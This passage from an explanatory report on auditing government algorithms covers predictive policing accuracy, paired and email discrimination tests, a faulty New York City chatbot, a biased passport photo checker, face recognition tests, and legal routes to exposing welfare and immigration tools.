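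PredPol was more likely to predict crime in neighbourhoods with fewer white residents. Poorer areas also received more predictions. The software predicted about 2,900 crimes in 29 months at one low-income housing complex in Elgin, Illinois. A mostly white area four miles to the north received 154 predictions.

The company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data incomplete and erroneous. He complained that it included predictions made for at least 20 departments after their contracts had ended, but the reporters had already removed those. He did not dispute that the reports were genuine. His more substantial objection was that the software mirrored reported crime and so directed police to the people most at risk of becoming victims. The demographic comparison cannot refute this, because a neighbourhood with more predictions may really have had more crime.

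### Were the predictions right?

An auditor who checks the predictions against later crime reports also needs to know where police went. If officers visit a box and no crime follows, the prediction may have been wrong, or the officers may have deterred someone. Plainfield, New Jersey, was unusually suitable for a test because it was the only one of the 38 jurisdictions to release enough of this data, and its police said they had almost never used the software to direct patrols.

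The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) started with 23,760 predictions from February to December 2018. The reporters removed the 129 predictions whose boxes officers had visited during the predicted period, which left 23,631. They counted a prediction as correct if police recorded a crime of the predicted type in the box during the predicted shift, and they enlarged the boxes slightly to allow for imprecise addresses.

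Of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 were correct, or 0.6%. Of 10,141 burglary predictions, 0.1% were correct. The software predicted 34 of the 336 crimes of the types it was meant to predict. Geolitica did not respond to the findings.

The Markup judged the software's predictions to be slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which seems too harsh for robbery and assault. The software named about 360 locations over 297 days. If all 139 reported robberies and assaults had been spread evenly across those locations and half-day shifts, a random pick would have been right about 0.07% of the time. The software did several times better. Its advantage was small for burglary, where a random pick would have been right about 0.05% of the time.

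But no police force sends its officers to random places. Crime clusters on a few blocks that officers already know, and the police chief in Elgin wrote that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. A more useful test would compare the software with a list of the locations with the most past reports. Even at 0.6%, officers who followed the predictions would have found no matching crime in more than 99 of every 100 boxes.

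### Records show where officials looked

Both studies of PredPol relied on crime records, which the software also learned from. American government surveys found that victims reported only 40% of violent crimes to the police in 2020. White victims report violent crime less often than Black or Latino victims, and people with higher incomes report crime less often than poor people. A wealthy white area can therefore look safer in the records than it is.

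Police patrols distort the records further. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn from the urn determines where the only police officer goes, and the ball is put back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added, which makes a return visit more likely.

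Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one neighbourhood and an 11% chance in another. Although the chances are almost equal, the second neighbourhood gets all the patrols in the long run. If the chances are exactly equal, the final split depends on luck and on the balls in the urn at the start, so the system never detects that the two places are the same.

MacDonald argued that PredPol avoided such problems by using crimes that victims reported, though police told The Markup that its data also included incidents reported by officers. In the model, residents' reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. The neighbourhood with the 10% rate should get 48% of patrols. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it 46% if residents' reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, and 38% if residents' reports have a tenth of the weight of officers' discoveries. The distortion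 may therefore be minor for burglary, which victims often report, and severe for drug offences, which police mostly discover. Four of the agencies in The Markup's data used PredPol to predict drug crimes, against the company's advice.

An auditor who compares predictions with police records can be misled in the same way. Heavier patrols in an area produce more recorded crime, which makes predictions for that area look more accurate. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS has a similar problem because ProPublica could observe only arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police solved just 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may not have been caught. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, the recorded reoffending rate for Black defendants is too high compared with that for white defendants, and some of the apparently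 correct flags reflect policing as well as behaviour.

In welfare, officials also decide what counts as fraud. The Swedish agency estimated that parents defrauded the parental-benefit scheme of 800 million kronor a year. It reached this figure by treating every application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without investigating intent. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud. With a threshold of four days, just over 6% would have. Of 5,520 suspected cases that the agency investigated in 2022, it referred 1,686 to the police. Prosecutors reported 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains the following year.

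A welfare agency can reduce the first kind of distortion by checking applications at random, as Sweden's did. Police can't do the same, because nobody can draw a random sample of all crimes, including unreported ones. Victim surveys come closest, but they are far too coarse to test a prediction about one block on one evening.

Even agencies that could make such comparisons rarely do. *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, examined seven agencies, including the police and the Social Insurance Agency, and found that they knew little about the risk of ethnic discrimination in their decisions. Staff were unsure how to investigate it without breaking the rules on personal data. A few agencies had begun to use statistics, surveys and interviews for parts of their work. Riksrevisionen recommends that all seven examine the risk regularly, and warns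 that a gap between groups can have legitimate causes, which the agency must then look for.

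## Can testers pose as members of the public?

An auditor who has neither the model nor any records of its results can sometimes test the service by posing as a member of the public and sending it questions, photographs or applications. This has worked on a city chatbot, a passport website and thousands of offices that answer email. Testers rarely reach the systems that decide on welfare, visas or arrests, mainly because an invented applicant needs a convincing identity and lying to an agency can be a crime.

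Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, described five ways to audit an online platform:

- In a code audit, researchers examine the algorithm itself.
- In a noninvasive user audit, they ask real users what the platform showed them.
- In a scraping audit, a program sends the platform many queries without pretending to be a user.
- In a sock puppet audit, a program impersonates users, usually through false accounts.
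- In a crowdsourced audit, hired people or volunteers use the platform on the researchers' instructions.

Sock puppets and hired testers let researchers control who the applicant appears to be. Two invented applicants can differ in a single trait, like the copied records in the Rotterdam audit. Sandvig and colleagues preferred human testers because they feared that American law made it a crime for a program to pose as a user. Many people now call any invented user a sock puppet, whether a program or a person operates it.

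### The logic of a paired test

The method comes from investigations of housing discrimination. American fair housing groups have used paired tests to investigate landlords since the 1960s, according to *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014), published by the US housing department (HUD). HUD began the first national study of this kind in 1977, and its 2012 study used 8,047 pairs of testers.

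In *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey*, the economist Stephen Ross explains how a paired test works. Researchers match a white tester with a minority tester of similar age and appearance, assign both the same income and family status, and send them to ask about the same flat. Each tester reports separately on what happened, and someone else compares the reports.

If two testers get different answers, that proves little, because the flat may have gone to another tenant between their visits. Researchers therefore calculate two figures. The gross measure is the share of pairs in which the agent treated the white tester better. The net measure subtracts the share in which the agent treated the minority tester better. In HUD's 1989 study, when Black and white renters asked whether an advertised flat was available, agents favoured the white tester in 17.2% of pairs and the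 Black tester in 11.7%, so the net measure was 5.5 percentage points.

The net measure assumes that every result in the minority tester's favour was due to chance. That can be wrong, for example if an agent steers white people away from a flat in a minority neighbourhood. Ross suggests adding a second white tester, because differences between the two white testers show how much treatment varies for reasons other than race.

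A paired test also can't detect harm from a rule that an organisation applies to everyone equally, which seriously limits its use for auditing risk scores. It would have missed the bias in the Dutch student-grant algorithm, which gave identical scores to students with the same details, whatever their names. It might have detected bias among the agency's staff, who chose whom to visit and could see the names.

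### How many applications a test needs

Suppose an office refuses 10% of applicants from one group and 15% of equally qualified applicants from another. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size (the power). For two separate groups of applicants, the number needed in each is about

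n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 comes from the power, and p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates. With rates of 0.10 and 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or 682 applications per group. Slightly different versions of the formula give a few more, so a tester should plan for about 690 per group, or nearly 1,400 in total. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 10% versus 12.5%, would take about 2,500 per group.

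Sending both applications in a pair to the same official reduces the number of tests needed, because differences between officials no longer affect the comparison. Mikula and Montag (2023), in *Roma and Bureaucrats*, calculated that a paired design with 457 Czech officials could detect a five-point gap with 80% power. With separate groups, detecting a fall in the reply rate from 60% to 55% would take about 1,530 emails per group.

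If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, a single pair of tests can prove that it treats two otherwise identical people differently. The tester still needs many different pairs to learn how often this happens. An official or a chatbot may answer the same question differently from one day to the next, so the tester also has to repeat the question.

### Offices that answer email

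The largest tests of public services have used email, because researchers can send thousands of messages cheaply and don't have to prove who they are to ask a question. For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2017), Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos emailed 19,079 local offices in the United States in spring 2015. They signed each email with one of two names that Americans associate with white people, such as Greg Walsh, or one of two associated with Black people, such as DeShawn Jackson. The emails asked simple questions, such as what the opening hours were or which documents were needed to enrol a child in school.

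Offices answered 71.7% of the emails with white names and 68.0% of those with Black names. The gap was widest among sheriffs' offices, at 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between counties. Replies to Black names were also less likely to include a greeting or address the sender by name. Six weeks later the researchers wrote again and signed every email as an estate agent, to check whether officials were treating Black senders differently because they assumed they were poorer. The gap barely changed.

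Giulietti and colleagues found no gap at job centres, but they emailed only 731 of them, so their result is compatible with anything from a penalty of about five percentage points for Black names to an advantage of about seven. Mikula and Montag did find a gap at Czech job centres in 2019, where officials answered 60% of emails from senders with typical Czech names and 53% of those from senders with Roma names. Spelling and grammar made a bigger difference, with officials answering 64% of well-written emails and 48% of badly written ones. Neither ethnicity nor literacy affects entitlement to unemployment benefit.

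Counting replies can miss discrimination altogether. Hemker and Rink (2017), in *Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination*, asked German welfare offices which documents were needed for a benefit claim. According to The Local, a news site, the offices answered all 408 emails but more often gave incomplete information to senders with Turkish or Romanian names. *Discrimination in Universal Social Programs* (2023) reports a test of more than 18,000 German childcare centres. Invented parents with migrant names were 4.4 percentage points less likely to get a reply, and the replies they did get were less helpful and offered fewer places.

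All these experiments tested human officials, so they provide no direct evidence about AI. But they give an idea of how officials treat the public without it, which an auditor needs to know before blaming a gap in treatment on software. The experiments also stopped at the first enquiry. For example, none of the invented Czech job seekers went on to claim a benefit.

### A chatbot and a passport website

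New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to tell business owners which rules they had to follow. In March 2024 The Markup published a test of it, which the newsroom later republished as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026). Reporters typed in questions that a landlord or shopkeeper might ask and compared the answers with the law. The bot wrongly answered that businesses could refuse cash and take a share of workers' tips. It also answered that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal in the city except in some small buildings.

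These reporters didn't need a paired test, because each question had a correct answer. They had to repeat questions, though, because the bot's answers varied. It once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but it gave the wrong answer to all ten staff members who asked the same question. This is strong evidence of a fault but not a precise error rate. A bot that answered correctly a quarter of the time would still give ten wrong answers in about 6% of such tests.

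The city replied that the bot had given thousands of people accurate answers. The reporters couldn't check this, because they had chosen the questions themselves and had no record of what real users asked. But anyone could repeat the test. After The Markup told housing lawyer Rosalind Black what it had found, she questioned the bot herself, and it told her there were no limits on residential rents.

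A tester also has to record when each answer came, because the agency can change the system once it knows about the test. After publication, a tenants' lawyer asked the bot whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord failed to make repairs, and it firmly said no. For *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), reporters asked the same question twice in the same words, and both answers differed sharply from the one the lawyer got. The city had meanwhile added a warning against using the bot for professional advice, but the bot still told a reporter that it could be used for that. The city had taken the bot offline by February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

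Britain's online passport service uses software to check whether applicants' photographs meet the rules. In 2020 the BBC ran photographs of more than 1,000 politicians through it. The checker rated photographs of women with dark skin as poor quality 22% of the time, compared with 9% for men with light skin. PetaPixel's *UK Passport Photo Checker Shows Bias Against Dark-Skinned Women* (2020) describes the women as more than twice as likely to fail. By the formula above, about 120 photographs per group are enough to detect a gap that large.

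The politicians were different people photographed in different conditions, so lighting or background could account for part of the gap. But the government's own research also found problems related to skin colour. Biometric Update's *UK knowingly deploys biased facial recognition passport checking system* quotes a document, released after an FOI request, in which the Home Office acknowledged that people with very light or very dark skin had trouble providing an acceptable photograph. It had introduced the checker anyway because "the overall performance was judged sufficient to deploy". The BBC's test added an estimate of how large the problem was.

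The chatbot and the photo checker were unusually easy to test because both responded immediately to anyone who visited the website. A tester could also stop before applying.

### Testing the supplier's product instead

When testers can't reach a government system, they can sometimes buy the product behind it and test that as a substitute. Amnesty International planned to do this with the matching software used in Telangana but could not afford to. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) spent $12.33 testing Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon sold to police forces and to anyone else with an account.

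The ACLU built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and used Rekognition to search it for all 535 members of Congress. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. These were 11 members of colour (about 10% of that group) and 17 other members (about 4%). The gap is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain because there were so few errors.

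Amazon objected to the ACLU's confidence threshold. Rekognition gives each possible match a similarity score, and the ACLU had accepted scores of 80% or more. Amazon said this threshold was unsuitable for identifying people and that police should use a much higher one, which it soon specified as 99%. It reported that it had repeated the search at 99% with a much larger set of faces and found no false matches.

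A higher threshold does reduce false matches, as the objection says, but 80% was the default and nothing in the product made police change it. In January 2019 the news site Gizmodo reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a prominent Rekognition customer, did not use a threshold at all. The ACLU's test showed what the product could do at its default setting, but it could not measure how many people the police had wrongly identified, because that also depends on their photographs, their database and what officers do with a match.

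Later tests have confirmed that errors depend heavily on both the product and the threshold. In 2019, the US standards institute found large racial differences in false matches, but it could detect no such difference in some of the products it tested. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition for testing. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search custody photographs. At one low threshold, the software wrongly returned a match in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

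British police chiefs had known about this bias and raised the threshold to reduce it. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that they had reversed the decision a month after making it, because forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. A supplier's recommended setting is therefore poor evidence of the setting police use, and an auditor who runs a substitute test should report results at several thresholds.

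### Why welfare, visa and police systems are harder to reach

Welfare applicants usually have to give a national identity or insurance number, an address and a bank account, which the agency checks against other records. An invented claimant would fail these checks before any fraud model produced a score. Even a convincing false identity would lack the history that many models use, such as the records of contact with caseworkers used in Rotterdam. Visa applicants often have to give fingerprints as well. Testers can't use this method on police watchlists, because people don't apply to be on them.

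False-statement laws are a further obstacle. In the United States, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can face up to five years in prison. An invented income on a benefit application plainly could count as material, though an invented name on a question about opening hours is unlikely to. In Britain, knowingly making a false statement is an offence if it is done to obtain a benefit or for any other purpose connected with benefits law, so a tester who planned to refuse the money would still be at risk.

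Housing testers face the same barrier. According to HUD's article, they cannot legally put fraudulent information in a rental or loan application, so even a government-funded study can't use paired testers to test the final decision. HUD adds that such studies may therefore underestimate discrimination.

The third difficulty is that fake cases create work for staff. If a caseworker needed an hour for each application, the 1,380 in the earlier example would take about 37 working weeks, while real claimants waited. Invented claims could also end up in the agency's training data for its next model. Mikula and Montag limited the work for staff by writing to no more than three officials at each job centre, which also made colleagues less likely to notice similar emails.

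Sandvig and colleagues acknowledge that audit studies waste innocent people's time without their consent, but argue that evidence of discrimination can be important enough to justify it. They contrast these studies with one from 2001, in which a business professor studied customer service by falsely telling New York restaurants that they had given him food poisoning. Restaurant owners sued him and his university. Members of the British parliament made a similar complaint after academics emailed them as fictional constituents during the pandemic. In *Sending politicians fake emails is sometimes necessary*, Gaddis, Crabtree and nine colleagues (2021) replied that researchers would know much less about discrimination without such studies.

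*Auditing Ethics* proposes that researchers weigh the harm of a test against what they could learn by other means. By that standard, deceiving an agency is harder to justify if it publishes good outcome data and easier to justify if it refuses every request. *Advantages, challenges and limitations of audit experiments with constituents* reviews designs that involve less deception. To test a welfare system, for example, a watchdog could recruit real applicants instead of inventing them and compare their results, but it couldn't control how the applicants differ.

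### What the US government's own auditors can do

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, can lawfully test an agency by sending it fictitious applicants. GAO is part of the state, so its tests are not outside audits, but they show what the method can do with legal authority. *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (Bagdoyan, 2025) reports preliminary results from GAO's tests of the federal website where Americans buy subsidised health insurance.

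The GAO created 20 fictitious people. In October 2024 it applied for insurance for four of them, using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued and incomes low enough to qualify for a subsidy. Investigators followed the website's instructions as an ordinary customer would, and in some cases produced counterfeit documents. All four applicants were approved, including some who were asked for proof of identity, citizenship or income and sent none. The GAO then sought insurance for all 20 for 2025, and 18 still had it that September, at a cost to the government of more than $10,000 a month.

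Bagdoyan warns that these results do not show how common fraud is. Twenty invented people are enough to prove that false applications can succeed, but they are not a sample of real applicants. The GAO also tested only whether the system accepted people it should reject, whereas a watchdog would usually want to know whether it rejects people it should accept. The GAO could test for that with the same method, by inventing eligible applicants and varying their names or languages.

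### Computer-access law and safe harbours

In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues worried mainly about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against unauthorised access to computers. Prosecutors could argue that anyone who broke a website's terms of service, for instance by opening a false account, had no authorisation to use the site. Sandvig and several others sued the government over the law in 2016. Two of the plaintiffs wanted to create fictitious job seekers to test hiring websites for discrimination.

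In March 2020 a federal judge ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a public website's terms of service was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Because the planned research was therefore legal, the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protected such research. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. It held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money had not violated the act, because he was allowed to use the database and his motive was irrelevant. The court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can put part of a computer off limits, or whether written rules can too.

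In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people merely for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites that prohibit them. The policy does not prevent companies from suing or closing accounts, and a later administration can withdraw it. Still, a tester who types questions into a public chatbot now runs little risk under federal computer-access law. These rulings do little to protect someone who submits a false benefit application, because the laws against false statements still apply.

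British law is less clear. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, and it has no public-interest defence for journalism or research. It is unclear whether breaking a website's terms makes access unauthorised. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who find and report security flaws. A defence limited to security might not protect someone testing for bias.

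A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects testers from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Most proposals concern companies. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, asked Facebook to let journalists and researchers use temporary accounts and collect public data if they protected users' privacy. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that AI companies agree not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith.

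Governments have already accepted part of the idea. Since 2020, US federal civilian agencies have had to publish a policy for people who look for security flaws in their systems, including a promise not to take legal action over good-faith work. Fair housing law goes further in recognising testers. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that testers can sue. It held that a Black tester had suffered a legal injury when an agent falsely told her that no flats were available, even though she never meant to rent one.

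A safe harbour for testing a benefits system would need an exemption from the false-statement laws, which a promise from one agency may not provide. It would also have to limit the number of invented claims and require testers to withdraw them before any money was paid. A legal right to submit invented cases to a separate copy of the system would avoid most of these problems, since no claim would reach a caseworker or the agency's records. But tests on a copy would not cover how officials act on the system's results.

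## What do affected people, their files and lawsuits reveal?

An invented claimant rarely gets past a welfare agency's identity checks, but real claimants have already been through the whole process. They can describe what happened to them, demand the agency's data about them, and sue. They usually don't know whether software picked them out, and auditors using this approach spend much of their effort finding out.

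### Testimony about Denmark's welfare algorithms

Udbetaling Danmark (UDK) pays many Danish benefits, including pensions, housing support and maternity pay. Its data unit links records on residents' income, housing, family and residence, and its models produce a list of people to investigate for fraud or error. By 2019 it reportedly had about 60 such models. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes a two-year investigation of them.

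From May 2022 to April 2023, the researchers read the law and earlier studies, examined model documents that Lighthouse Reports had obtained, and consulted nine academics, journalists and charity leaders. Between September 2023 and January 2024, they held focus groups and 34 interviews. They spoke to benefit recipients and officials, including UDK's data scientists and municipal fraud investigators. They also sent FOI requests to UDK, the employment ministry, the data protection authority and the fraud-control units of four municipalities.

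Charities found most of the witnesses. One introduced the researchers to six women who had come to Denmark as refugees, and a disability organisation hosted focus groups with 12 people. LOKK, the national organisation of women's shelters, surveyed its caseworkers, and 25 of the 45 shelters replied. The survey asked whether residents had the devices and digital ID they needed to apply for benefits, and whether UDK had accused any of them of maternity-benefit fraud. One caseworker can answer for many residents, and women hiding from violent partners don't have to talk to a stranger.

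Even with this help, few people who had been through a fraud investigation would talk, because they feared a backlash from the authorities. One person who spoke to Amnesty's researchers said it was like "sitting at the end of the gun".

The interviews provide good evidence of the strain that constant checks cause, but little about the algorithms. Danish law does not require an agency to tell people that an algorithm started the case against them. Cases can also start with an anonymous tip, a police report or a routine municipal review, and the person under investigation may not be able to tell the difference.

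To study the models themselves, Amnesty relied on redacted design documents. One model, Really Single, predicts whether people who claim a single person's supplement are single. It gives considerable weight to inputs about housing and "atypical" residence, which could count against families where several generations live together. Another, Model Abroad, scores the strength of a person's ties to other countries. According to the documents, UDK uses this score to narrow its search for fraud, not to identify fraud directly, and prioritizes people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area.

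Amnesty International concluded that Model Abroad discriminates directly by nationality, ethnicity and migration status. The documents support the claim that foreign ties attract extra scrutiny, but they don't show how many people the model flagged or how often it was wrong. UDK refused a joint audit in February 2024. When Amnesty then requested results broken down by group, UDK replied that it held no demographic data and continually overwrote its records of high-risk cases. If that is true, UDK can't check its own models for bias over time either. UDK rejected the criticism and said its controls were proportionate, lawful and aimed at paying the correct benefits.

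### From single complaints to a pattern

Advice charities, legal aid offices and shelters often notice a faulty system before anyone else because they see many clients with the same unusual problem. Reuters Institute's *How journalists can hold algorithms accountable in India* advises reporters to establish what the rules say should happen, document what actually happens, and use clients' case files to trace individual decisions. In the Indian state of Haryana, for example, a family database listed living people as dead and cut off their benefits. One such case could be a clerk's mistake, but several with the same reason on file suggest a fault in the database.

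To get from one to the other, a charity has to record every case in the same way, noting the benefit, the date, the exact wording of the letter, the reason given and the outcome, especially whether the agency reversed its decision on appeal. Britain's Child Poverty Action Group collects cases from benefits advisers across the country through its Early Warning System.

It also helped win a case in which a pattern exposed a faulty rule. Universal Credit's computer counted wages by the date they arrived. When a payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid early, some people appeared to earn two salaries in one month and none in the next, so their benefit varied sharply from month to month. Four working mothers with this problem sued, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government's failure to fix it was irrational. They needed only their payslips, benefit statements and a calendar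 to show the fault.

Bias is much harder to demonstrate this way. If 30 of a charity's 40 clients under investigation are migrants, that may only mean that the charity mostly serves migrants. It is fairer to compare them with clients who come to the same charity about something else. If only a third of those are migrants, the difference is worth an FOI request, though it could have causes other than bias.

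### Pooling people's files

Under European and British data protection law, a subject access request is free, and the organisation normally has a month to answer. One person's file can reveal a score, a flag or a caseworker's note. A watchdog has to combine many files to see how a system treats people in general.

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used personal data requests to study 258 British Uber drivers and more than 1.5 million trips. The procedure would be much the same with a government agency. Each driver signed a document allowing Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit, to request their data from Uber. A typical response contained 40 to 45 files. The researchers worked out what the fields meant from Uber's guidance and drivers' earnings reports, then checked their interpretations with the drivers. They wrote software to clean and join the files,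 and staff ran it on a dedicated laptop in the nonprofit's office. Names and email addresses were removed before the data reached the researchers' own computers.

The files had no number linking a payment to a trip, so the researchers matched them by time. In February 2022 the field that had contained the passenger's fare began to contain something else, so the researchers could not calculate Uber's share of fares for the following year. An auditor who had not checked the field against real fares could have mistaken this change in the data for a change in Uber's behaviour.

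The pooled data revealed a pattern that no driver could have seen alone. After Uber introduced variable pricing in 2023, its median share of fares rose to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. Its average share stayed at 25%, consistent with the company's earlier statement that its share was stable. Of the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards. The study can't prove that the new pricing caused this, since demand and the number of drivers also changed.

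The main weakness is that volunteers are not a random sample. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that drivers who sign up may be the ones who already had problems with Uber. They also found that their sample was somewhat young, with 58% of the drivers under 40, compared with 52% in an earlier study based on Uber's own records and 32% of all London private-hire drivers. Even a sample with the right ages could contain too many unhappy drivers.

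Relying on volunteers could severely distort an audit of a fraud model. Suppose an agency flags 10% of claimants, and flagged people are four times as likely as others to donate their files. About 31% of the donated files would contain a flag. If flagged migrants are also too frightened to take part, as some people were in Denmark, the auditor could miss a real difference between groups. Selection rates from volunteers are therefore unreliable unless the auditor can check them against official totals. Comparisons of the same people before and after a change are more reliable, and a single file is enough to prove that an agency uses a certain input.

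Germany's OpenSCHUFA project shows both the method's appeal and this limit. In 2018 two NGOs asked the public to request their records from Schufa, the country's main credit rating agency, and donate them. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Peeking into the Black Box*, data teams at Der Spiegel and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk used the files to count the donors an automated process had rated as credit risks, a label that can keep someone from getting a phone contract or a flat. The teams could not estimate the share of such people in the whole population, and Schufa's formula stayed secret.

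### The Home Office's tool for immigration enforcement

In Britain, files obtained for individual clients have helped expose a system that the government doesn't tell migrants about. The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases its enforcement staff should deal with next and what action to consider. Privacy International obtained information about how it works only after a year of FOI requests and a complaint to the Information Commissioner.

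The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Commissioner's ruling on a separate FOI request, includes the Home Office's own account of IPIC as a set of rules that include or exclude cases and return the results in order of priority. The department said that the tool is "not trained" and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. A member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation, with no targets for either. The Commissioner accepted this description and let the Home Office withhold the criteria, reasoning that people could use them to make their cases look unimportant. The requester had objected that migrants would also need to know the weights and be able to change the relevant facts about themselves. Lighthouse's reporters had made a similar argument in Rotterdam.

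Immigration lawyers could see the tool's output in their clients' Home Office files, which they routinely request because these are often the best record of a person's immigration history. *Data Protection Bill Briefing Report*, by the immigration lawyers' association ILPA, gives the example of the Windrush generation, long-settled Commonwealth citizens who had to prove their right to live in Britain. When the firm Duncan Lewis searched its clients' files for mentions of IPIC, it found recommendations with reasons, such as barriers to removal or a failed application for an emergency travel document, according to PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms*.

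Files can also contradict an official answer. FOI documents indicated that in August 2023 the Home Office had dropped a second tool, which reviewed the electronic tagging of migrants, because it saved too little work. But correspondence from 2024, supplied by Wilson Solicitors, referred to automated recommendations about moving a client to a device not fitted to the body. The firm also says that IPIC's recommendations inform decisions on detention and removal, and that the tool can filter people by nationality.

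In August 2025, Privacy International combined this evidence with the FOI documents in a complaint to the Information Commissioner, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*. The complaint alleges that the design of the tools nudges staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, so some decisions may in effect be automated. The Home Office responds that staff are free to reject the recommendations. The share that staff accept would be useful evidence, though a high share could also mean that the recommendations are good. The client files can't show this share because they come from people who had already hired a lawyer.

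The Commissioner does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. In *Automated Discrimination*, an October report for the Open Rights Group, Chiusi (2026) still described IPIC as opaque and complained that officials routinely cite national security when they refuse FOI requests about AI in immigration.

The Home Office can refuse subject access requests too. According to a Home Office policy document, an "immigration exemption" in British data protection law lets it restrict people's rights where full compliance would be likely to prejudice immigration control. The Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the exemption lacked proper safeguards, and the government has since had to rewrite it twice.

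People who get their files and find a mistake may struggle to have it corrected. In November 2026 the Commissioner reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a border watchlist system introduced in October 2024. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) reports that in the first ten days, border staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer change the records. The Home Office had also told staff to leave personal information out of these requests, which made it virtually impossible to tell whose record was wrong. Because of inaccurate data, people were wrongly held for extra checks.

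### Rights to an explanation

A file may show that a system flagged someone without showing why. EU law gives people two ways to ask.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. This right mainly covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects, and agencies tend to argue that an official made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in its December 2023 Schufa ruling, which held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a welfare flag, because the flag leads to an investigation and may not determine its result.

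In February 2025, the court explained what the information has to contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't rule out disclosure in advance.

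The ruling could help auditors as well as individuals. An answer such as "with two fewer changes of address you would not have been selected" is like a single result from the copied-dataset test that reporters ran on Rotterdam's model. A charity that collected several hundred such answers could begin to see which facts make the model more likely to select someone, provided the agency's explanations were accurate.

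Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even when a decision is not fully automated. If an authority relies on the output of a high-risk system for a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can restrict this right. The Commission's proposal to postpone the rules on high-risk systems made it uncertain when people could use the right in practice. According to Amnesty's Danish report, systems that public authorities already use must meet the high-risk requirements by August 2030. Neither the AI Act nor the court's 2025 ruling binds the Home Office, since Britain has left the EU.

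### Idaho had to reveal its formula

A lawsuit can force an agency to hand over documents it has refused to give anyone else. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, and a judge can enforce the demand.

In 2011, Idaho began using a new formula to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. Some people's budgets fell sharply, and the letters they got didn't properly explain why. The ACLU of Idaho sued in 2012, and the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action for about 4,000 people. The state called the formula a trade secret, but the judge ordered the state to disclose it.

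The state's budget tool turned out to be a spreadsheet. According to the ACLU's lawyer, Richard Eppink, the state had built it from past cases but had thrown out about two-thirds of the records because of errors and gaps. The remaining records overrepresented one part of the state, and experts found basic statistical flaws in the formula. In 2016, the court ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. It ordered the state to fix the tool, test it regularly and give people a proper way to challenge their budgets.

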